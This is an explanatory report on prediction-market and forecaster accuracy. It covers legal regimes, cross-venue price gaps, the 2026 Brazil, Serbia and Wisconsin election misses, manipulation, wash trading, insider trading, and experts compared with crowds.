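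Bias, noise and information each have a separate effect on the Brier score. Take events that happen 20% of the time. Forecasting 30% for all of them worsens the score by 0.01 because of bias. Forecasts that are right on average but swing up or down by 15 points at random worsen it by 0.0225 because of noise. A forecaster with information might sort the same events into two groups, one with a 10% chance and another, half as large, with a 40% chance. That would improve the score by 0.02 compared with saying 20% every time.

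Satopää and colleagues found that selecting, training and teaming forecasters all improved accuracy, largely by reducing noise. This was surprising for the training, which was designed to reduce bias.

Reducing noise helps an individual forecaster much more than it helps a crowd, because averaging already cancels most random errors. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were still clearly better than the ordinary crowd's. Most of this remaining advantage probably came from information, because the superforecasters were better at discrimination but barely better at calibration. This would also explain why adding more ordinary forecasters doesn't close the gap, since extra people mainly cancel noise.

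### Choosing people or choosing a market design

According to Atanasov and colleagues, Strijbis and Arnesen (2019) found that a prediction market's accuracy depends more on its design than on who trades in it. The marginal trader hypothesis, which holds that a few informed people can set the price, may explain this. If it is right, swapping one ordinary group for another makes little difference as long as both include such people. But a bad design can stop them from trading effectively. For example, the Good Judgment Project's order-book market was less accurate than its LMSR market, which had similar volunteers.

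In the project's superforecaster experiment, who took part mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the experiment compared ordinary volunteers with people who had proved their skill over a season or more, a much stronger form of selection than changing the age, sex or politics of the traders. The market and the poll were also both well designed, so neither held its participants back much. An organiser without scores from past questions can still choose a better market design, while one with several seasons of scores can probably gain more by picking the best forecasters.

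## Do the law and the country change accuracy?

The law limits which forecasters and market designs an organiser can choose. These limits differ between countries, so a difference in accuracy between an American exchange and a British one may have little to do with their traders' skill.

### How legal rules affect a forecast

Shutting people out of a market lowers its accuracy if they know something that the remaining traders don't. A market on a Brazilian election that excludes Brazilians loses people who read the local papers and hear their neighbors discuss politics. Accuracy may still fall only slightly, because a few well-funded foreigners who follow the Brazilian polls could move the price to the right level. A cap on stakes limits how far those traders can move the price.

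Fees can keep a market's price from matching what traders believe. For years PredictIt took 10% of each profit and 5% of each withdrawal. Someone who deposited 90 cents, bought a contract at that price, won and withdrew the money would get back about 94 cents. They would expect a profit only if the chance of winning was above about 96%, so the price could stay at 90 cents even if every trader believed the chance was 95%. Taxes work in a similar way. Britain taxes bookmakers but not their customers' winnings, while the US taxes the winnings.

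The law can also delay a market until it is too late to attract many traders. In September 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees futures and event contracts, stopped Kalshi from listing contracts on control of Congress. Kalshi sued and won a year later, but its House district markets opened only days before the 2024 election and had little trading. More time might have made them more accurate, though small contests attract little money anyway.

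Legal rules affect whether one person can trade on two venues at once. Traders who can do so buy a contract where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which brings the two prices closer together.

### The main legal regimes

American academic exchanges have relied on "no-action letters", in which CFTC staff promise not to take action against an exchange that meets certain conditions, such as small stakes. Kalshi holds a full federal license. Polymarket now has an offshore site and a separate American exchange.

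| Venue | Legal position | Who can trade | Limit on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | No-action letters of 1992 and 1993 | The public | $500 per person |
| PredictIt | No-action letter of 2014. The CFTC withdrew it in August 2022, but PredictIt stayed open while its case went through the courts. Federal license in September 2025 | US residents | $850 per contract, then $3,500 from July 2025 |
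| Kalshi | Federal license since November 2020 | Mostly Americans | High, set contract by contract |
| Polymarket (offshore) | Closed to Americans under a CFTC settlement of January 2022 | People in countries that don't block it | None |
| Polymarket (US) | Separate, federally licensed exchange, open since December 2025 | Americans | Set contract by contract |
| British bookmakers | Licenses under the Gambling Act 2005 | Adults in Britain and some other countries | Each bookmaker decides, customer by customer |
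| Betfair | Same as British bookmakers | Same as British bookmakers | Whatever other customers will match |
| Hypermind, Metaculus, Manifold | Mostly outside gambling law, because forecasters stake no money | Almost anyone | Not applicable |

Bookmakers and Betfair work under the same British law but treat informed bettors differently. A bookmaker sets its own odds and may cut the stakes of customers who keep winning, which weakens the influence of the people most likely to be right. Betfair matches customers with one another and takes a commission, so it has less reason to turn winners away.

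Some countries block prediction markets. Polymarket shut out French customers in November 2024 after France's gambling regulator began to look into it, and Singapore blocked the site in January 2025. Brazil's finance ministry ordered blocks on Polymarket and Kalshi in April 2026.

Blocks on prediction markets don't always work. In July, Martinez (2026) reported in *Brazil Banned Prediction Markets. They Keep Growing Anyway* that the platforms were still gaining ground in Brazil. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Brazil's Attorney General Weighs Action Against Polymarket Over Election Markets* that Polymarket's markets on the October election were still reachable there in mid-September.

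### One event at two prices

If legal borders and separate venues didn't matter, the same event would have the same price everywhere. Gebele and Matthes (2026) tested this in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, using 102,275 events on ten real-money venues, including Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt, from 2018 to August 2025. They excluded sports, play-money sites and betting exchanges such as Betfair.

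Venues describe the same event in different words, so the researchers first had to match contracts across platforms. For each event, a program picked out the 20 most similar descriptions on other platforms. A language model then compared the rules to see whether two contracts would pay out in the same circumstances, or whether one outcome implied the other. For example, if Trump wins at least 300 electoral votes, he also wins the election. Human readers who checked the results put the rate of false matches below 2%.

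About 6% of the events had a match on another venue. These were mostly prominent questions that stayed open for several weeks, while the median market lasted little more than a day. Among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2 to 4 cents apart per dollar of payout, even after allowing for trading costs. Usually the same venue had the higher price most of the time.

A trader can profit from a gap like this by buying opposite contracts on the two venues. Suppose "yes" costs 57 cents on one venue and 60 cents on another, where "no" costs 40 cents. Buying "yes" on the first and "no" on the second costs 97 cents, and one of the two contracts must pay $1. The profit is about 3%, which is excellent if the event is ten days away but poor if it is a year away. Because the contracts are on different venues, the trader can't cancel one against the other, and the money is locked up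 until both resolve.

Gebele and Matthes think this is the main reason the gaps last. They simulated a trader who, starting in 2022, always bought the highest-yielding matched pair and held it to the end. The trader made 15 trades in 800 days and gained more than 1,200%. A large fund would have gained much less because its own orders would have closed the gaps, but the result suggests that few people competed for these profits.

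Small differences in settlement rules add risk. Kalshi settles its contract on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport. In the 2024 presidential race, Polymarket paid out when the news networks called the winner, whereas Kalshi waited for the inauguration.

That difference explains part of the gap in Trump's price, which averaged 2.4 points higher on Polymarket in the last month of the campaign. To profit from the gap, a trader had to buy "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket, and both bets would have lost if Trump had won the election but died before taking office. Polymarket's "yes" contract was therefore worth slightly more. If there was a 1% chance that Trump would not take office after winning, the difference in rules was worth about 0.6 points, or a quarter of the gap.

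The law also contributed to the price gap. Kalshi mostly served Americans and Polymarket was closed to them, so few people could legally trade on both. Gebele and Matthes say this explains only part of the gap. They also argue that such gaps don't come from disagreement about the event, which is harder to accept because locked-up money explains why a gap lasts but not why one venue usually has the higher price. Two crowds with different beliefs would produce that pattern, and the law is one reason the crowds differ.

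Gaps of this size reduce accuracy only slightly. A 4-point error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, about a tenth of the gap between the superforecasters and Polymarket in the 2026 Senate races. A much bigger risk is that every venue is wrong in the same direction, as happened in Brazil.

### Brazil's runoff

Brazil's October 2026 presidential election went to a runoff between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Election*, reported that two weeks before the first round, opinion polls showed a tie, but Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the British exchange Smarkets all made Flávio Bolsonaro the favorite. The four markets favored the same candidate even though they operate under different laws and PredictIt caps stakes.

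Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October by about 47% to 45%. The next day, Polymarket gave him an 85% chance of winning the runoff and Kalshi gave him 82% (Petrov, 2026, *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil’s Runoff*). On the morning of the runoff, 25 October, Polymarket gave him 81%. Lula won by 51.8% to 48.2% (Landymore, 2026, *“Prediction” Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*).

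The Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin blamed thin trading and who was trading. Traders exchanged less than $32 million on Polymarket between the two rounds, out of about $249 million over the whole campaign, according to *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发* (张), a Chinese summary of Levin's column. Because of the April block, nearly all the people who moved the price were outside Brazil, including American cryptocurrency traders. In September, Elon Musk, a longtime supporter of the Bolsonaro family, had reposted a message about the favorable odds. About 86% of Kalshi's users are in the US, according to *巴西大选翻车后，预测市场还靠谱吗？* (一个生物狗的科普小园, 2026), a Chinese column that also blames traders' reliance on indirect news about Brazil.

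Some Brazilians probably did trade, since the site remained reachable. Polymarket's public records identify accounts, not people, so nobody outside the company can easily count the Brazilian traders.

The local polls were close to the result. Datafolha, a leading Brazilian pollster, had the candidates tied three days before, and a BTG Pactual/Nexus poll on the eve of the vote had Bolsonaro ahead 50.5% to 49.5%. Levin thinks it is hard to justify an 80% chance from those numbers.

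By a rough calculation, a price of 80% required an expected lead of nearly four points, if the error in a polling lead has a standard deviation of 4.5 points (an illustrative figure). The two polls give Bolsonaro an average lead of half a point, which makes his chance of winning about 54%. Brazilians have learned to expect the Bolsonaros to beat their polls. In the 2022 runoff, Datafolha's last poll had Bolsonaro's father, Jair, four points behind, and he lost by 1.8. Adding that 2.2-point error to the son's lead raises the chance to about 73%.

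Past runoffs also favored Bolsonaro, since the first-round leader had won all seven of Brazil's presidential runoffs from 1989 to 2022. Rybaltowski (2026), in *Surprise win by Lula in Brazil*, notes that Lula was the first candidate since 1989 to win from second place. But the smallest first-round lead in those earlier runoffs was about five points, so Bolsonaro's two-point lead was a much weaker sign. The traders seem to have been overconfident, though by less than the gap between their 80% forecast and a tied poll suggests.

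Professional investors made the same mistake. Brazil's currency and its main share index rose before the vote, and shares lost about $130 billion in value after Lula won. If the investors had judged the race for themselves, their mistake would be evidence against blaming the prediction-market traders' ignorance. But Levin suspects that many of them took their odds from the prediction markets.

### Serbia and Wisconsin

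Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the eventual losers of elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had all "polled as high as 90%". The Journal must have meant market prices, since Brazil's opinion polls were tied.

Serbia also voted on 25 October 2026. Aleksandar Vučić had resigned as president to lead his party's list in a parliamentary election against the Student List, which grew out of a protest movement. *Serbia's Students Celebrate Win in Belgrade* (Rojas, 2026) reports 52.73% for the students and 39.15% for Vučić's list.

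A month earlier, Polymarket had given Vučić's list a 60% chance of winning and the students 41%, according to the North Macedonian news page TIME.mk's *Полимаркет отвори „обложување“ на победникот на изборите* (2026). On the separate question of who would be the next prime minister, Vučić stood at 69% and the students' candidate at 19%, according to the Serbian daily Дневник's *ВУЧИЋ НА "ПОЛИМАРКЕТУ" РАСТУРИО СРДАНОВИЋА* (2026). The students won by more than 13 points. They had taken the lead on Polymarket only on election day, while people were still voting, and then with just a 52% chance, according to fax.al's *Polimarket tashmë po shpall fituesin e zgjedhjeve në Serbi!* (2026).

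Polymarket's Serbian markets had far less trading than its Brazilian ones. Five days before the vote, traders had exchanged just over $3.2 million across the Serbian markets, according to *Fogadásokat kötnek a szerbiai választásra a Polymarket online előrejelzési és fogadási platformon* (2026) by Vajdaság MA, a Hungarian-language site in Serbia.

The odds at Meridian, a local bookmaker, were even further off. On 12 October, they implied that Vučić was twenty times as likely as the students' candidate to become prime minister, according to the Serbian tabloid Kurir's *MERIDIAN OBJAVIO NOVE KVOTE ZA IZBORE!* (2026). That is about 95% to 5% if nobody else had a chance. These odds are only a rough guide to what Serbian bettors believed, because they reflect the bookmaker's own judgment and wish to limit losses as well as customers' bets.

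Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, on 11 August 2026, was the biggest miss of the three. Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Opinion polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). The price had a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for Polymarket's price on the morning of Brazil's runoff.

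Grigera Naón lists two more American upsets. In May, Kalshi gave Representative Thomas Massie about a 75% chance of winning a Republican primary in Kentucky, but he lost. In June, Kalshi and Polymarket gave the reality-TV personality Spencer Pratt about the same chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he came third.

### Ignorant foreigners, bad polls or bad luck

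If the markets failed in Brazil because foreigners lacked local knowledge, they should do better where the traders are local. The Wisconsin market is evidence against this, since most of Kalshi's users are American and the price was further off than in Brazil. The comparison is imperfect because a trader in Texas may know as little about Wisconsin as about Brazil. Meridian's odds are also evidence against the local-knowledge explanation, since the bookmaker has Serbian customers and its odds leaned further in the same direction as Polymarket's.

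The useful information in Brazil was also easy to find. Datafolha publishes its polls, and people don't need Portuguese to read the numbers. Foreigners may not have known how much to correct them. Some Brazilians would have made the same correction, because the Bolsonaros had often done better than their polls, while others might have noticed late changes that the polls missed. The Chinese column mentions Lula's turn to national sovereignty and a surge of young supporters on social media in the three weeks between the rounds.

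Poor polling explains the market's error in Wisconsin better than the one in Brazil. In Wisconsin, the polls had the wrong candidate well ahead and traders followed them. In Brazil, the two late polls missed the final lead by about four points on average, an ordinary error in a close race, and market prices implied much more certainty than the polls did. Without opinion polls to compare with the prices, we can't tell whether traders in the Serbian market misread the polls or were misled by them.

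The exchanges prefer to explain such misses as bad luck. After Wisconsin, one of Kalshi's founders wrote that "5% is not 0%", and The Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) defends the markets over Brazil. A single upset is weak evidence against a market. Lula had a 20% chance of winning if the market's 80% for Bolsonaro was right, and a 46% chance if the polls' implied 54% was right, so his win was only 2.3 times as likely under the polls' figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now give the polls' figure about a 70% chance.

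Journalists picked the contests in Wisconsin, Brazil, Kentucky and Los Angeles because the favorites lost, so the four upsets together are weaker evidence against the prices than they appear. If the prices were all correct and the results were independent, the chance that all four favorites would lose was about 1 in 1,600. But if the exchanges listed 100 elections in 2026 and each had a favorite at 90%, about ten upsets would be normal, and a reporter could choose the worst four.

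The markets look more accurate over the full record up to 2025. Le's estimate for political contracts on Polymarket implies that those priced at 80% paid out about 88% of the time. But Le didn't separate the results by country, so prices could have been less accurate for foreign elections than for American ones without changing the average much.

### Country, law, platform and question change together

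Brazil's election differed from an American one in at least four ways that could affect accuracy. The law was meant to keep local people out of the market. The market was small compared with the one on the 2024 US race, where traders exchanged billions of dollars. The polls had a history of underestimating one side, and the runoff left only three weeks for new information to reach the price. One election isn't enough to tell which of these differences affected accuracy, if any did.

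Comparisons between venues have the same problem, since PredictIt and Polymarket differ in their fees and traders as well as their caps. Markets on the same election can also be about different outcomes. Serbia had separate markets on the winning list and the next prime minister, and the choice of prime minister may depend on bargaining after the vote. The Journal reported that three days after Israel's election in October 2026, traders still couldn't agree on who would lead the next government.

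Changes in the law at a single venue offer a better test. When PredictIt's cap rose from $850 to $3,500 in July 2025, the exchange kept the same website and many of the same users. Researchers could measure the gap between its prices and Betfair's on the same events before and after the change. If the cap had been distorting prices, the gap should have shrunk. PredictIt's own scores would not isolate the cap's effect, because they also change with the elections on offer.

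Testing the value of local traders would take two venues with the same contract, one open to local people and one closed to them. Brazil could have provided this. Its stock exchange, B3, has event contracts and wanted to open them to small investors, as Cruz (2026) reported that September in *Brazil's Exchange Courts Small Savers as Lula Targets Betting Apps*. Later that month, however, the government ended Brazil's licensed betting market by decree, with the sites due to go offline on 6 October, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Brazil Bans Sports Betting and Online Casino by Decree*. If B3 listed an election contract with the same rules as Polymarket's, comparing the two prices would show whether Brazilians saw the race differently, and repeating the comparison over several elections would show who was right more often.

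## Can a large bettor or an insider distort the forecast?

A trader with enough money can outweigh everyone else in a market. This improves the forecast if that trader knows more than the others, but some people want the price to be wrong. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) notes that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market on Middle Eastern politics after critics warned, among other things, that terrorists could trade in it to distract attention from their real targets.

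### Who pays for a false price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins is worth 50 cents, and the candidate's campaign wants the price to be 60. Anyone who sells at 60 cents expects to make 10 cents per contract, so sellers keep coming and the campaign has to keep buying. If it buys a million contracts, it spends $600,000 and expects to get back $500,000. It expects to lose the other $100,000 to the people who bet against it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate, because the chance to win this money attracts informed traders.

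The correction depends on people who have money and are willing to wait. In this example, the sellers have to tie up 40 cents per contract, or $400,000 in all, until the event resolves. They also have to be confident the buyer is wrong. If they suspect the buyer knows something they don't, they will raise their estimates and sell less.

Rasooly and Rozzi modeled how traders respond when someone pushes the price. Each trader's estimate becomes λp + (1 − λ)π, where p is the market price, π is the trader's original estimate and λ is how much they learn from the price. If a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance, the price jumps to 55% and λ is 0.5, their estimate rises to 52.5%. This halves the gap between the price and their estimate, which is their reason to sell. In simulations with eleven traders who learned nothing from the price (λ = 0), a push from 50% to 55% faded by only about 40%,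 because the traders disliked risk and didn't bet enough to undo it. The push faded more when there were more traders, and not at all when λ was 1.

Some manipulators can afford to lose money on a contract because distorting its price makes them money elsewhere. In September 2024 Polymarket ran a side market whose payout depended on the price in its main presidential market on 6 September. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports traders' allegations that wealthy bettors were placing large orders in the main market to win $4 million in the side market. They didn't succeed, according to *A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation* (2024) by Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College. Polymarket could have removed this incentive by not basing one market's payout on another's price.

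### The French trader of 2024

A month later, a few Polymarket accounts bought about $30 million of contracts on Donald Trump, and the contracts' price rose. Sethi told the Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely cause. He had studied an apparent attempt to manipulate the 2012 election market on another exchange, Intrade, and the new purchases also came from a very large buyer. Crane and Strumpf recount that he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

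The accounts belonged to a French national with a background in finance who went by "Théo". He was betting for profit, according to *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). CoinDesk (2024) pointed out that his use of several accounts fitted this explanation. Spreading purchases out stops the price from rising before the buyer has finished, while a manipulator wants it to rise. In *How the Trump Whale Correctly Called the Election*, the Journal confirmed that he was behind the accounts but couldn't verify his claim to have "absolutely no political agenda".

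He also had information that other traders lacked. He believed that polls missed Trump supporters who were reluctant to admit their choice, so he paid the pollster YouGov to ask people how their neighbors would vote. After seeing the results at the end of October, he raised his stake to $80 million, according to an article republished by the newsletter Grey Swan Fraternity. But he had bet the first $30 million before commissioning the poll.

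It is hard to tell how far the bettor moved Trump's price. On Polymarket, it rose from 50.8 cents on 6 October to 60.1 cents later that month. On PredictIt, which capped stakes, it rose only from 51 to 55 cents, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Isn't this just someone rich*. Crane and Strumpf found that over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's price averaged only one to two points above those of Betfair and the British bookmakers. That gap would roughly measure the effect of the bettor's purchases if they had affected only Polymarket. But Aktuğ and Torul found that Polymarket and Betfair led price movements that year, so prices on the other venues may have partly followed his purchases.

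Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* compares Polymarket with Metaculus, where the large bettor could not use money to move the forecast. Until early October, the two forecasts moved together, with Metaculus about four points less favorable to Trump. They diverged when the bettor began buying in bulk. The post argues that Polymarket's price for Trump was about ten cents too high. That would be a much larger effect than the comparison with Betfair suggests, but the estimate assumes that the Metaculus forecasters were right.

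Other traders could still move the price against the French trader. On 3 November the economist Justin Wolfers pointed out that Trump's price on Polymarket had dropped from 66% to 54%, even though the French trader had added to his bets at the end of October.

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that the large bettor on Trump pushed the market towards accuracy, and against his own interest, because a higher price made his contracts more expensive. Trump's victory alone is weak evidence that the bettor made the market more accurate. The price rise in mid-October mostly reflected his interpretation of public polls, so anyone who read the price as the combined view of thousands of traders gave his opinion far more weight than they realised.

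### Small pushes that last

In 2004, Wolfers and the economist Eric Zitzewitz concluded from the evidence then available that attempts to manipulate prices had little effect except for a short time. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, the play-money site, between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 yes/no markets with at least ten traders each and randomly assigned them to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until each price rose 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until each price fell 5 points, and left the third alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move this far.

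| Time since the bet | Gap between markets pushed up and pushed down | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, markets with more than the median number of traders undid 33% of the push, and the rest undid 17%. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others. This fits the idea that traders defer less to the price when they can consult another forecast, though the Metaculus difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

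Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points at an average cost of about $16. The gap again narrowed but remained six days later, when the site announced the end of those markets.

These pushes did little damage to accuracy. After 60 days the average price was still about 2.8 points off, which adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score. A manipulator who bet repeatedly could do more damage. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a 4-point push would last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and look more like an informed bet. They didn't test this, and in their sample the busier markets were harder to manipulate.

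### Traders who deal with themselves

Wash trading means buying and selling between accounts that belong to the same person or to partners, so that volume rises but nobody's position really changes. US law bans it. Polymarket's offshore site didn't check identities or charge trading fees, and users expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency, so they had a reason to trade with themselves.

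Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for wash trades in Polymarket's public records, which show accounts but not their owners. They scored each account by how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards the scores of the accounts it traded with. A market maker also closes positions often, but it trades with all kinds of accounts, which lowers its score. Accounts that kept a very high score traded almost entirely with others like themselves.

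By this measure, nearly 25% of all volume from November 2022 to October 2025 was probably wash trading. The share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The overall share peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, dropped below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% that October. Sirolly and colleagues can't prove that any particular trade was fake, but direct transfers of money between many of the flagged accounts support their estimate. The research firm Chaos Labs gave a higher figure for the presidential market, about a third of volume (Fortune, 2024).

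Wash trading doesn't have to move the price. Yash Kanoria, one of the study's authors, told Fortune (2025) that it adds neither liquidity nor information. It mainly makes the crowd look bigger than it is. If the 17% share for elections applied to the presidential market, about $0.6 billion of its $3.6 billion in trades would have been wash trading. Polymarket also ranked the markets on its home page by the past day's volume, so fake trades could draw attention to a contract.

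### What insiders add and whom they drive away

Economists disagree about whether insiders, who know something the public doesn't, should be allowed to trade. In October 2024 the news site Decrypt published a debate between Hanson and Zitzewitz of Dartmouth College. Hanson argued that insiders make prices more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market. Zitzewitz replied that unregulated insider trading would ruin a market's reputation and scare off the people who supply liquidity, making prices less accurate.

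In a standard model by Glosten and Milgrom (1985), insiders can keep other people's research out of the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens, a share α of orders comes from insiders who know the result, and everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell. After a buy order, the chance of the event is (1 + α)/2, so a market maker who sells for less than that loses money on average. If 2% of orders come from insiders, the market maker can break even by buying at 49 cents and selling at 51. If 20% do, the prices have to be 40 and 60. Someone whose research shows that the chance is 55% then has no profitable trade, so the price doesn't reflect that research.

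Bartlett and O'Hara measured informed trading in 478,167 Kalshi markets by how much orders moved prices. Orders moved prices more in markets about a single company or person than in those on broad subjects such as the economy. Insider trading could explain the difference, because a company's staff may know its plans while nobody knows next year's inflation rate. Careful outside research could also explain it.

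Market makers on Kalshi have coped so far because they make enough from casual traders to cover their losses to better-informed ones. This suggests that the harm Zitzewitz fears isn't inevitable. But Kalshi bans insider trading, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if insiders could trade freely.

Contracts about companies are becoming more common. Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) counted 6,509 contracts that referred to S&P 500 companies on one leading platform in the first three months of 2026, up from 149 in all of 2024.

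### Maduro, the Nobel Prize and Iran

In April 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a soldier who had helped plan the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly used classified intelligence to bet $33,000 on Polymarket that the raid would happen, and cashed out roughly $400,000. Sethi writes in *Guessing Games* that the account had opened only a couple of weeks before the raid and bet only on Venezuela.

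These amounts imply that the account paid an average of about 8 cents per contract, so the market price still reflected a low chance of the event while the account was buying. This weakens Hanson's argument, because insiders make the most money when their trades don't move the price. A small, well-hidden purchase can earn a fortune while giving the public almost no information. A large one would have improved the forecast, but it might also have warned Maduro.

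In October 2025 Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado, placed in the hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). If a leak caused the surge, it made the market more accurate, but only for a few hours before the announcement.

Sethi points out that insider trading also makes manipulation easier. Some traders use software to find accounts that seem to belong to insiders and copy their bets. A manipulator can therefore open a new account, place bets that look like an insider's, and, once the copying has moved the price, bet the other way from a second account.

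An account opened on 14 January 2026 spent over $40,000 betting that the US would strike Iran that day, at an average price of 15.6 cents. The price more than tripled while the account was buying, peaking at 55 cents, but there was no attack. Sethi thinks it quite likely that the trader had heard of a real plan but not of its postponement. The trader could also have profited by using a second account to bet against an attack at the higher price. Selling 100,000 contracts at 50 cents, for example, would have earned $50,000, more than covering the loss.

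### The rules on insiders

In February 2026, the CFTC issued an advisory asserting that it can prosecute people who misuse confidential information in prediction markets. It brought its first such case in April, according to Katten. That month, Kalshi fined and suspended three candidates for federal office who had bet on their own races. Kalshi and Polymarket have also barred politicians from trading on their campaigns, athletes from trading on their leagues, and employees from trading on contracts tied to their employers.

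Hanson objects to these bans. "You want them trading," he told Fortune. *Different Markets* (2026) similarly argues for little or no regulation of informed trading on prediction markets but strict rules against manipulation. Securities law does roughly the opposite, because insider trading in shares can undermine a company's valuable rights to its own information, whereas a prediction market's main product is the information in its price.

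This argument is weaker when the insider can decide the outcome. A candidate who expects to lose could buy contracts on their own defeat and stop campaigning, and an athlete could bet on losing and play badly. The price would become more accurate only because the trader had changed the event to match the bet.

### Which designs are exposed

| Design | Large bettor | Insider | One person with many accounts |
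|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped market | Can move the price, but others can profit by correcting it | Can earn a lot, though the price may barely move | Can inflate volume |
| Capped market | Has little influence, but so does anyone correcting an error | Earns little, so has less reason to trade | Can get around the cap unless the venue checks identities |
| Thin play-money market | Can move the price cheaply, sometimes for weeks | Has little reason to trade | Can pool the points each account receives |
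| Prediction poll | Has no more influence than anyone else | Counts as one forecast among many | Can shift the average |

Under PredictIt's old cap of $850, the French trader's eleven accounts could have staked only $9,350 on one contract. At the soldier's odds, an $850 bet would have returned about $10,000. But prices in a capped market can still be distorted if its traders copy a distorted price from an uncapped market.

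A prediction poll is protected against large bets but not against fake participants. If 100 forecasters say 50% and a manipulator enters 20 fake forecasts of 100%, the average rises to 58%. The organiser therefore has to check identities or give little weight to accounts without a track record. Weighting by track record limits the influence of most fakes, but also that of a newcomer with inside knowledge.

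## Do expert panels forecast better than crowds?

An organiser worried about fake accounts can select named forecasters for their knowledge of the subject. Whether such a panel forecasts better than a crowd depends on the subject. The two are about equally accurate in economics, specialists are much more accurate on influenza, and specialist knowledge adds surprisingly little in world politics. These comparisons are often between two crowds, because many of the best expert forecasts are averages of many experts' forecasts.

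### Political experts

The best-known evidence against experts comes from a project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for almost 20 years and published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). Each question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

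In Tetlock's study, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of these. Accuracy was related to the experts' style of thinking, but not to their credentials, ideology or access to secret information. The experts Tetlock called "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, often called events certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. The "foxes" drew on many sources, doubted themselves more and did better than chance.

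The "dilettantes" who matched the specialists in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* also had PhDs and were forecasting outside their own field, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb, 2022). People often cite Tetlock's study as proof that amateurs forecast as well as experts, but undergraduates did far worse. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the three answer options included nothing absurd, such as growth of a million per cent, so the format hid some of the experts' advantage over ignorant people. The experts were also filling in a survey with nothing at stake, probably off the top of their heads.

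These results are for individuals working alone. Averaging their forecasts would have cancelled some of their errors, so the study is weaker evidence about panels than about individual pundits.

A few of the project's questions covered much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers after the last deadline had passed. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and produces evidence, such as enrichment plants, that specialists know how to interpret.

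The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons depends partly on which events happened to occur. Their lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it. The samples were also small. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant field and saw the topic as central to their profession. They also warn that specialists have a career incentive to exaggerate the dangers they study.

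### Intelligence analysts

In November 2013 a Washington Post column reported that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than the average intelligence analyst who could read secret intercepts. People still repeat the claim, but the study they usually cite made a different comparison.

From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, using points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

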